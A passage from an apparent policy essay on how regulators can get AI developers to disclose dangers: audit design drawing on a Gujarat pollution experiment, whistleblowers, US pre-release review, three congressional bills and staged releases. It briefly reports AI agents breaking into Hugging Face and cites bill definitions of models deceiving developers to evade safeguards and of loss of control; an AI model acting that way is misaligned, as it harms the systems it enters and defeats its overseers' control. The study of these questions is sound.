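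A developer therefore can't tell what penalties it would avoid by reporting itself. The EPA and the FAA publish the terms of their leniency, but the task force promised no leniency and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public immediately. Anthropic reported itself anyway, perhaps out of conscience or concern for its reputation, or because police and officials had records that could have exposed the incidents.

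### The Gujarat experiment

Self-reporting is attractive to a company only if someone else might discover the problem. Many regulators rely on private auditors for this, and the audited company usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement in Gujarat, India.

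Under a system that began in 1996, highly polluting plants there hired auditors to measure their pollution in three visits a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could bar an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

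The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
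- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

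The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms taking part. Some auditors still misreported. Auditors recorded airborne particles just below the limit at 39% of plants, but repeat checks found such readings at only 14%.

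Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

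The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. But reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this part helped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says Gujarat's regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015. The regulator also adopted fees set in advance, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation.

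### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

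The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before the company's standards are due, so the auditor may start work without knowing what to check the company against.

The commitments follow an accord that the White House announced in September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Before the text came out, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that questions about enforcement remained open.

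If each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, it will have the same power over that auditor that Gujarat's plants had under the old rules. An auditor known for harsh reports could lose business from all six companies. Even competent auditors could misreport, since some of the audit firms that misreported in Gujarat were more truthful when someone other than the plants assigned and paid them.

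A regulator could charge developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms working in the first year. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some of them may already work for the developer. Repeat checks may be easier, because a second team can rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model, whereas pollution changes from day to day. Auditors' judgments about whether a company manages its risks well would be harder to check for accuracy.

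The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Clayton may instead let AI companies set up their own body for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

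Government funding doesn't guarantee independence either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. An assessor that doesn't need a developer's money may still have to please politicians who want the model released or who dislike its developer.

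### What auditors can see and publish

Gujarat's auditors could measure chimney emissions, but an AI auditor may need the developer's help to see anything beyond the model's answers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Sometimes it could only send requests to a model for a few weeks, while at other times it could also read the model's written reasoning and ask staff about its training.

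An evaluator's access limits what its tests can show. A model may refuse a dangerous request only because of a safety filter that a determined user could remove, so the evaluator also needs a version without the filter. The evaluator may also need internal documents to learn whether the developer saw the same danger and how the developer responded. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of assurance, from short audits with limited information to continuous checks that could remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

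METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to their models, which they let it use for free. A confidentiality agreement can also give a developer control over what METR publishes. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers couldn't know what METR would have written without that condition, though the condition doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings.

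A regulator could let developers redact trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but still get the full report directly from the auditor. It could also require developers to register each evaluation publicly when it starts, as drug companies must do for many trials. Some pending US bills would require outside verification, which would make it harder for a developer to withdraw access after a bad result.

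### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a test that an auditor never hears about, so a developer that fears a whistleblower has more reason to self-report the result.

Employees often have a lot to lose by speaking out. OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal.

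California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against punishment covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers such a danger may not be protected.

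Protection from dismissal doesn't compensate a whistleblower whom the rest of the industry won't hire. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large American corporate frauds came to light, and found that the prospect of a financial reward helps explain why employees report them. An AI regulator could pay informants a share of any fine. It would need to check their claims, since rewards also attract people with weak evidence or a grudge.

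Some of the employees who know most about a concealed risk helped to conceal it and fear punishment. Angelucci and Han examine whether authorities should reduce penalties when such employees report their firm. They note that leniency schemes for companies often protect the employees involved too, while schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare. If a regulator promised leniency only to whoever reports first, a developer would have a reason to disclose before one of its staff does.

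### Personal liability and missing records

A company may treat a fine as a cost of business, but an executive who signs a false statement can go to prison. American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Britain goes further for self-driving vehicles and can also prosecute individuals who withhold safety information.

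Such cases are hard to prove. In a deal with prosecutors over the 737 MAX, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software. Prosecutors then put one of them on trial. His lawyers argued he was a scapegoat, and the jury acquitted him. A law aimed at whoever wrote the document may miss senior managers who made clear they didn't want bad news.

An AI regulator could ask a senior executive to certify a complete list of the dangerous-capability tests the company has run, including those it abandoned. An executive can find out which tests took place, but can hardly promise that a model is safe. The list would also stop the developer from pretending it had run no tests.

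Severe penalties can make developers avoid learning about risks or writing them down. Suppose a written warning would raise the chance of discovery from 1/4 to 1/2. With a penalty of 400, writing the warning adds 100 to the company's expected penalty. If lawmakers double the penalty, it adds 200. Staff may then discuss dangers only by phone, or send every finding through lawyers in the hope of keeping it out of court.

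Some American states tried to solve this problem for pollution by limiting the use of companies' environmental audits as evidence in court. The EPA objected that this would let companies hide evidence of violations. Its own policy offers leniency only to companies that disclose their violations. This seems a better model for AI because the regulator at least learns about the danger.

Penalties should be heaviest for falsifying or destroying records and for skipping required tests, and much lighter for a developer that finds a danger and reports it. The regulator should also specify which records developers must keep and treat a missing record as a bad result. A developer can avoid writing a memo, but a large test leaves computing bills and job logs, which an auditor can compare with the company's list of declared tests.

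## Government review of AI models before release

No US federal statute requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the government describes its reviews as voluntary. But it has forced one developer to shut off models that were already in use, and it reportedly influenced who could use another developer's models.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against attack. Section 3 deals with new AI models and gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system of review:

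- The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
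- The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, so a launch under the order would be staged, with the government seeing the model first, the partners second and everyone else later. Participation is voluntary for the developer.

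The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, so it doesn't stop them from restricting a model under another law, such as the one on export controls.

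Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or leaked what they learned, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order and would have to rely on a contract or another law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Developers that do take part may face more probing questions about their training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Federal systems would then hold sensitive details from several companies, which would attract spies and criminals.

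### What the government did

Before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The government made further testing agreements in May 2026.

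*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities in April. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state safety laws.

The government then used an export-control order against Anthropic, which shut off Fable and Mythos and later restored them. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and contrasted this with the executive order's voluntary approach. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and they aren't designed to decide whether a product is safe enough for the public. Nothing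 in Order 14409 would have warned developers that export controls might be used this way.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a limited group of users. According to press reports, the government controls who gets access to new models, which would go further than the joint selection of partners in the order. The White House has said it does not approve releases.

On 4 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its oversight of AI models. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) calls the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard" and its standards for judging national security risk opaque. The senators belong to the opposition, but their complaint about secret standards is hard to dispute, because the administration finished the framework that month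 and did not publish it.

More than two months later, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. This matters in Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on companies' willingness to let it test their models.

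Observers still regarded the system as a form of approval on 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House issues no licences, but it can still greatly influence releases. A developer that has seen the government shut off a rival's model will probably hesitate to release one against officials' wishes.

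In practice, the American system resembles staged approval. Access starts with the government and a few partners and widens later, and officials have shown that they can interrupt it. Unlike with California's permits for driverless cars, the public can't read the conditions for moving to the next stage.

### Predicting what a report will cost

A developer that finds a danger before release will want to know how officials would respond to that particular finding, but it cannot learn this from the order or from the treatment of Anthropic. It might expect a review of up to 30 days based on the order alone, but fear losing access to a model that customers already use given what happened to Anthropic.

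The earlier invented example shows how this uncertainty affects disclosure. Full release is worth 100 to the developer, and a hidden risk has a one-in-four chance of being discovered. Suppose the developer finds a problem it could fix during a delay costing 10. If published rules limit the consequence of disclosure to that delay, a penalty of 40 for concealment is enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

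If the developer thinks officials are equally likely to impose the delay, allow only the limited release worth 40, or refuse permission altogether, it expects to lose about 57 by reporting the same fixable problem. It is therefore much more tempted to hide the problem, and the penalty has to be at least 227.

Vagueness has the opposite effect when a problem is so serious that clear rules would mean certain refusal. Getting the developer to report it would take a penalty of 400 under clear rules, but only 227 under vague ones, because the developer can hope that officials will be lenient. Unpredictable treatment therefore most discourages reports of problems that developers could easily fix, which should be the easiest reports for a regulator to get.

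Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret. Developers could train models to do well or badly on published questions, and attackers might learn from them which capabilities the NSA considers most useful. But officials could still publish the usual consequences of a bad result, how long each step takes and how a developer can appeal. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could help an individual developer but doesn't help newcomers plan.

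Letting officials choose how to respond also has advantages. New models can be dangerous in ways no rule anticipates, and officials limited to a fixed list of remedies might be unable to stop one in time. They could keep that flexibility for emergencies and still promise a milder response to a developer that reports a fixable problem early.

A developer may still disclose problems when government review is unpredictable, as Anthropic did in October when it reported incidents involving its own models. But outsiders had records of some of those incidents, and a developer might not disclose a problem that no one else had a record of.

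### China's registration of AI services

China has published much more of what it expects. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

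This is formally registration, in which a company tells the authorities about its service, but in practice officials examine the service and companies wait for them to finish before launching it. Critics say registration has therefore become licensing. The American framework has prompted much the same complaint.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lets companies estimate their chance of passing review before they apply, because they can run its tests themselves. It tells them to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.

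Clear targets make the process more predictable, but they don't necessarily lead companies to disclose unfavorable findings. A company can keep adjusting its model until it passes and report only the final result, much as a device maker could retest an update until it passed by chance. Passing may also be weak evidence that a model is safe in areas the test questions don't cover. Much of the Chinese standard concerns political and other prohibited content, so a company could comply fully without investigating whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

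China's system also shows that a duty to register can turn into a duty to obtain permission without a new law. If the authorities can delay a registration indefinitely, the company has to satisfy them whatever the law calls the process. An American law that only required developers to notify the government could change in the same way unless it set a deadline after which they could proceed.

### The case for a mandatory gate

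Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, is among those who support mandatory approval. The best argument for it is that a voluntary system is weakest against the developers that most need checking, because a developer that suspects its model would fail a government test can decline to take it. A developer that spends a month on a voluntary review may also lose customers to a rival that skips it.

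Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). They accused companies of not being fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. The groups want the government to set binding standards, and they want independent evaluators to examine models both before developers use them internally and before public release.

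The demand for earlier testing makes sense, because requiring approval only at public release would do nothing about a dangerous agent that a developer was already using on its own computers. But an earlier requirement would need to specify the point in development at which approval is required. Developers constantly run unfinished models to build and test them, and a regulator could hardly approve every run.

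Requiring approval before release can also improve disclosure, as it does for drugs, but drug approval has this effect partly because the FDA knows about each trial in advance. If AI developers did not have to give advance notice of their tests, they would have the same motive to win approval but could submit only their best results.

Supporters can also point to the improvised restrictions of 2026. If the government is going to stop some releases anyway, a law could give developers published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Bullock uses the Fable incident to argue for a federal statute and considers the draft Great American AI Act the best framework proposed as of July. But Bullock thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

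### The case against

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Center for Data Innovation, which studies technology policy, oppose mandatory approval. One objection is that delay does harm that nobody sees. A model held back for several months might have found flaws in hospital software or helped researchers with a new drug, and the people who would have benefited will never know. Drug regulation has the same problem, but the harm may be greater with a general-purpose model because it has so many uses.

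Requiring approval before release also favours companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Established developers may welcome that, and officials who talk mainly to them may come to share the developers' view of what is safe. Licensing could also be used for political ends. An administration might hold up a model because it disliked the developer or the model's answers, and say its reasons were classified.

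The government might also lack the staff to review models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI blueprint, points out that pre-release review is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that would do the testing. The blueprint relies on a new industry of private assessors, but the commentary suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

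If five developers each released a new model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models a year to review. If each review took 30 days, it would need to run two or three at a time, and more if it also had to review significant updates. An understaffed agency would have to delay good models or approve some without examining them properly. Neither would encourage developers to include alarming test results in their submissions if those results took longer to read.

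Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier favour voluntary review instead. That could work if people treated a refusal as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box of apples. Business customers might insist on a government review before they gave an agent access to their systems, and insurers might charge more without one. Developers with safe models would then volunteer, which would make those that didn't look worse.

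But outsiders can draw that conclusion only if they know who took part, and they learn very little from a confidential review under an unpublished framework. The government could improve the voluntary system by publishing a list of the models it has reviewed, with the dates and the amount of access each developer gave, even if it keeps the results secret.

Much of the disagreement depends on how bad and how reversible the worst outcomes are. If a faulty release can be corrected in a few days, voluntary testing followed by quick action may do less harm than a slow approval process. The case for requiring government approval before release is much stronger if a single release could cause a catastrophe, or if the developer publishes the model's weights and can't take them back. A law could require approval only for these releases, but officials would still need honest evidence from the developer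 to identify them.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December lawmakers had put forward three substantial bills. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a day after three members of the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

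| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers |
| How the government can stop a model | By withholding the approval it needs for release | The Commerce Secretary can block its release | By blocking a model it finds dangerous |
| Federal safety standards | Conditions for a licence | Binding | None that are binding |
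| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat |

MONITOR comes closest to a binary gate, since a developer would need a licence before release. The developer would have to give the verifiers and the regulator enough evidence to win approval, which should produce more disclosure than a voluntary review. But the developer would also have a reason to withhold a problem just before the decision. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies to assess and report risks. Monitors who saw the tests as they happened would make such problems harder to conceal.

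#### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI draft

The SAFE AI draft relies less on what a developer chooses to send. Government evaluators would work inside the company and test models before internal or external deployment. This would make concealment riskier, because the evaluators could notice that a test had been abandoned or that staff were worried about a result missing from the official file.

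Developers would still have disclosure duties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. This liability could give developers a reason to look for dangerous behaviour before release.

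The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how many resources go into developing them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also have a new reason to conceal capability gains, because a company whose model had improved unusually fast might lose permission to continue at that pace. It could gain by testing the model half-heartedly or reporting a weak result. Evaluators would therefore need to run their own tests as well as watch the company's.

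The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack the full system for identifying which models to halt. Developers might become more guarded in their voluntary reports while they waited for the rules.

#### Disclosure and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

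The July version of FRONTIER gives the most detailed account of what a developer might have to reveal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations. Duties then increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer in the July version | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
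|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each model it deploys, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A published safety framework, an annual compliance audit, and reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

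A developer has to exceed both amounts to move up a level. A stand-alone research company that spent $12 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would therefore stay at the lowest level. If it used its models only internally, it would publish no model reports and wouldn't have to report catastrophic risks from that use. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but only after the incident had happened.

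Those incidents include theft of the model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception reduces the danger that developers will avoid tests for fear of having to report the results. But it also means the government learns of a worrying test result only from the developer's other reports, unless a verifier or someone else raises it.

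The published reports on new models would cover capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers could redact trade secrets and information that might endanger security, but verifiers could see the unredacted material at any time. Verifiers would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much more room for argument than a test with a fixed pass mark.

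Each very large developer would have to hire its own verifier, an arrangement with some of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old pollution audits. The licensing rules in the July text are meant to address these weaknesses. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the regulator would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence.

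A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out. This gives verifiers a direct reason to be frank, because softening a report to please a client would risk their whole business. But a verifier might instead protect itself by reporting every conceivable problem, which would make it hard for the regulator to find the serious ones.

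#### Emergency powers with limits

Under the July version, a verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then order restrictions on the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding.

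The order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to have it lifted. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order was issued. The developer could also demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then challenge it in court. A developer with a fixable problem could use these rules to estimate the consequences of reporting it, which it can't do under an unpublished framework. Repeated renewals of the order could still make the full consequences hard to predict.

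Fines for breaking the disclosure and verification rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that hid one incident for 30 days would face at most $30 million, which is less than 1% of the three-year revenue threshold for a "very large" developer. That fine alone seems too low to deter concealment if the developer expects an honest report to stop a major launch. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of $10 million a day and criminal charges.

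The July version also made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected developers from some improvised responses, but might also have left the government with fewer options in an emergency the law hadn't foreseen. Hashim (2026) makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

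The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covered. The revised bill drops that restriction, so a developer might have to satisfy both Commerce and a state with its own standards. Developers would then find it harder to predict how much reporting a danger would hurt them, but a second regulator could notice what a developer had left out of its report to the first.

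## Staged release by AI developers and laws on risk disclosure

Congress hasn't passed any of these bills, so American developers still largely decide for themselves how to stage a release. California makes them publish an account of each new model's risks, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The European Union collects more of this information in confidence.

### From selected partners to open weights

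A cautious release can have up to five stages. The developer's staff use the model first, then selected partners, then users whose identity and work the developer has checked. The public gets access next, with safeguards. Some developers then publish the weights, which is the only stage they can't reverse.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It published the weights of a small version in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped before any step. In the main cases of 2026, the developers did not publish the weights, so they could also cut off access later.

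### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

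Anthropic chose the users, and in June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

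It is less clear what evidence justified the expansion. Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days, and its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) came after 45. In the update, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That shows the model was useful to defenders, but not how well Anthropic could stop someone at a partner organisation from misusing it. The June announcement mentioned weeks of work with partners and the US government, but gave no standard that the project had to meet before it could expand.

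In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a version of the model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

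Anthropic's two positions conflict less than they appear to. It had wanted safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without obstructing defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were less precise and blocked cyber work that could serve either attack or defense. According to SecurityWeek, outside testers who were offered rewards for getting past the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak (a general method of defeating them). This testing was better evidence for wider access than a count of software flaws because it tested the safeguards themselves, though Anthropic still decided how much testing was enough.

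After the government interrupted and then restored access to both models, Anthropic found a way to share Mythos's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and return a suggested patch. The customer gets the patch but cannot ask Mythos for an attack.

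### Daybreak

OpenAI offered access to more people. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) described three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use it with fewer restrictions, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as simulated attacks. OpenAI expected to widen access as it got better at verifying users, limiting what they could do and detecting misuse. CyberScoop described OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, as a more open alternative to Mythos that still controlled who had access.

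In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into an attack:

| Version | Requests completed |
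|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made little difference on these requests because Sol had also learned to refuse them. A regulator that checked only the filters would have missed the effect of the extra training, which was large.

OpenAI decides who gets into either tier. It checks applicants' identities, asks them to confirm that their work is authorised, and monitors their use. When it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published some test results but said the system card, a fuller report on the model's abilities and risks, would come later. Approved users could therefore start using the model before the system card was public.

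Days earlier, OpenAI had said it was delaying another model, Astra, because Astra reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this dangerous result before release, but it was already under scrutiny because it was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

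### One model under two names

On 9 November Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides which qualify. It keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

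The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly for ordinary users. On one set of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Under an all-or-nothing decision, Anthropic would have had to either withhold the whole model or give everyone its most dangerous abilities.

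Anthropic published a system card for the pair that covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the safety of agents, and includes an outside assessment by METR of the model's abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card section by section, and in one heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about one of the risks from autonomy. Critics can make such objections only when a developer has published something to examine.

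### Who can change a company's safety framework

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber capability, but not "Critical", under its Preparedness Framework. Such frameworks set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could create new routes to such harm and needs safeguards even during development.

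These thresholds resemble the conditions a regulator sets for moving to the next stage, but the company writes them, runs the tests and judges the results. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, senior managers decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its framework after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

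Both companies have loosened their commitments because of competition. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. That may be right, but developers can then drop a promised safeguard whenever keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

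The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework and comply with it. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments. A company that commits to a specific test breaks the law if it skips that test, but if it commits only to "appropriate" testing, a violation is much harder to identify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how much detail frameworks should contain. Requiring more detail would help only if companies also had to keep their commitments specific when revising them.

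### Four sets of disclosure rules

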